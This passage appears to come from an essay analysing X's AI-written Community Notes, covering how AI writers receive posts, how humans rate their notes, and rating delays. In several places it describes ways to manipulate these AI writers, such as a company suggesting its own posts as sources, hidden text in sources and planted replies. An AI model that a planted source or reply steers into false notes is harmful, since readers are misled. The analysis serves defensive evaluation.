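*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked in June 2026. The researchers run the system, so the figures are X's own. Posts reach the AI writers when users request a note or show doubt in other ways, such as by asking Grok whether a post is true. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its latest 50 notes before contributors see its work. It can then submit more notes a day if contributors rate them well. X displays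 a note only if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings.

The largest AI writer, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned a "helpful" rating. It searches the web and X, and one of its two writing models also receives a list of posts that users have suggested as sources, so the dam company could suggest its own posts. The writer can decline to write a note if it can't find adequate sources, and other models reject weak drafts. For posts with images or video, one of these models compares the draft with screenshots of its sources. This might catch a note based on hidden text, because screenshots usually don't show that text.

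X is also testing a version in which an experienced contributor flags a post and an AI system drafts the note. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), the system reads both the post and its comments, so it could read a planted reply. Contributors then rate the draft and can suggest changes.

Human raters should be good at rejecting abusive or obviously partisan notes, but they may do less well with a plausible note that links to the dam company's press page. Requiring agreement between people with different views offers little protection against a false statement that neither side has reason to doubt.

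Rating is also slow. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI writer on X and found that its successful notes took a median of 7.38 hours to be rated helpful, compared with 5.90 hours for notes by people. 13.07% of the AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 18.02% of the human ones, partly because AI writers started later and so received fewer ratings.

Renault and colleagues counted 6,400 requests a day to summoned bots in 2025. Applying the same process to them, with ten ratings per answer, would require 64,000 ratings a day. To reduce that workload, a platform could reserve human review for answers that many people are likely to see, or for cases where the assistant has found suspicious text.

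This system does little to deter an attacker who only wants to keep a post free of notes, because most proposed notes never appear. The Community Writer partly compensates by making a second attempt at some new posts after 45 minutes. It also reconsiders, again after one hour and three hours, notes that have not yet succeeded. A bot that had answered "not enough evidence" could also try again, although at Northmere it might have to keep checking for a week.

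Community Notes also can't publicly confirm true claims like this one, because its rules allow X to display notes that call a post misleading but not notes that support it. Wack and Warren found that contributors had written 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in their sample, none of which X could show. Human raters could therefore stop an AI-written note that wrongly called the Northmere post misleading, but they couldn't publish a note confirming to residents that the dam had failed.
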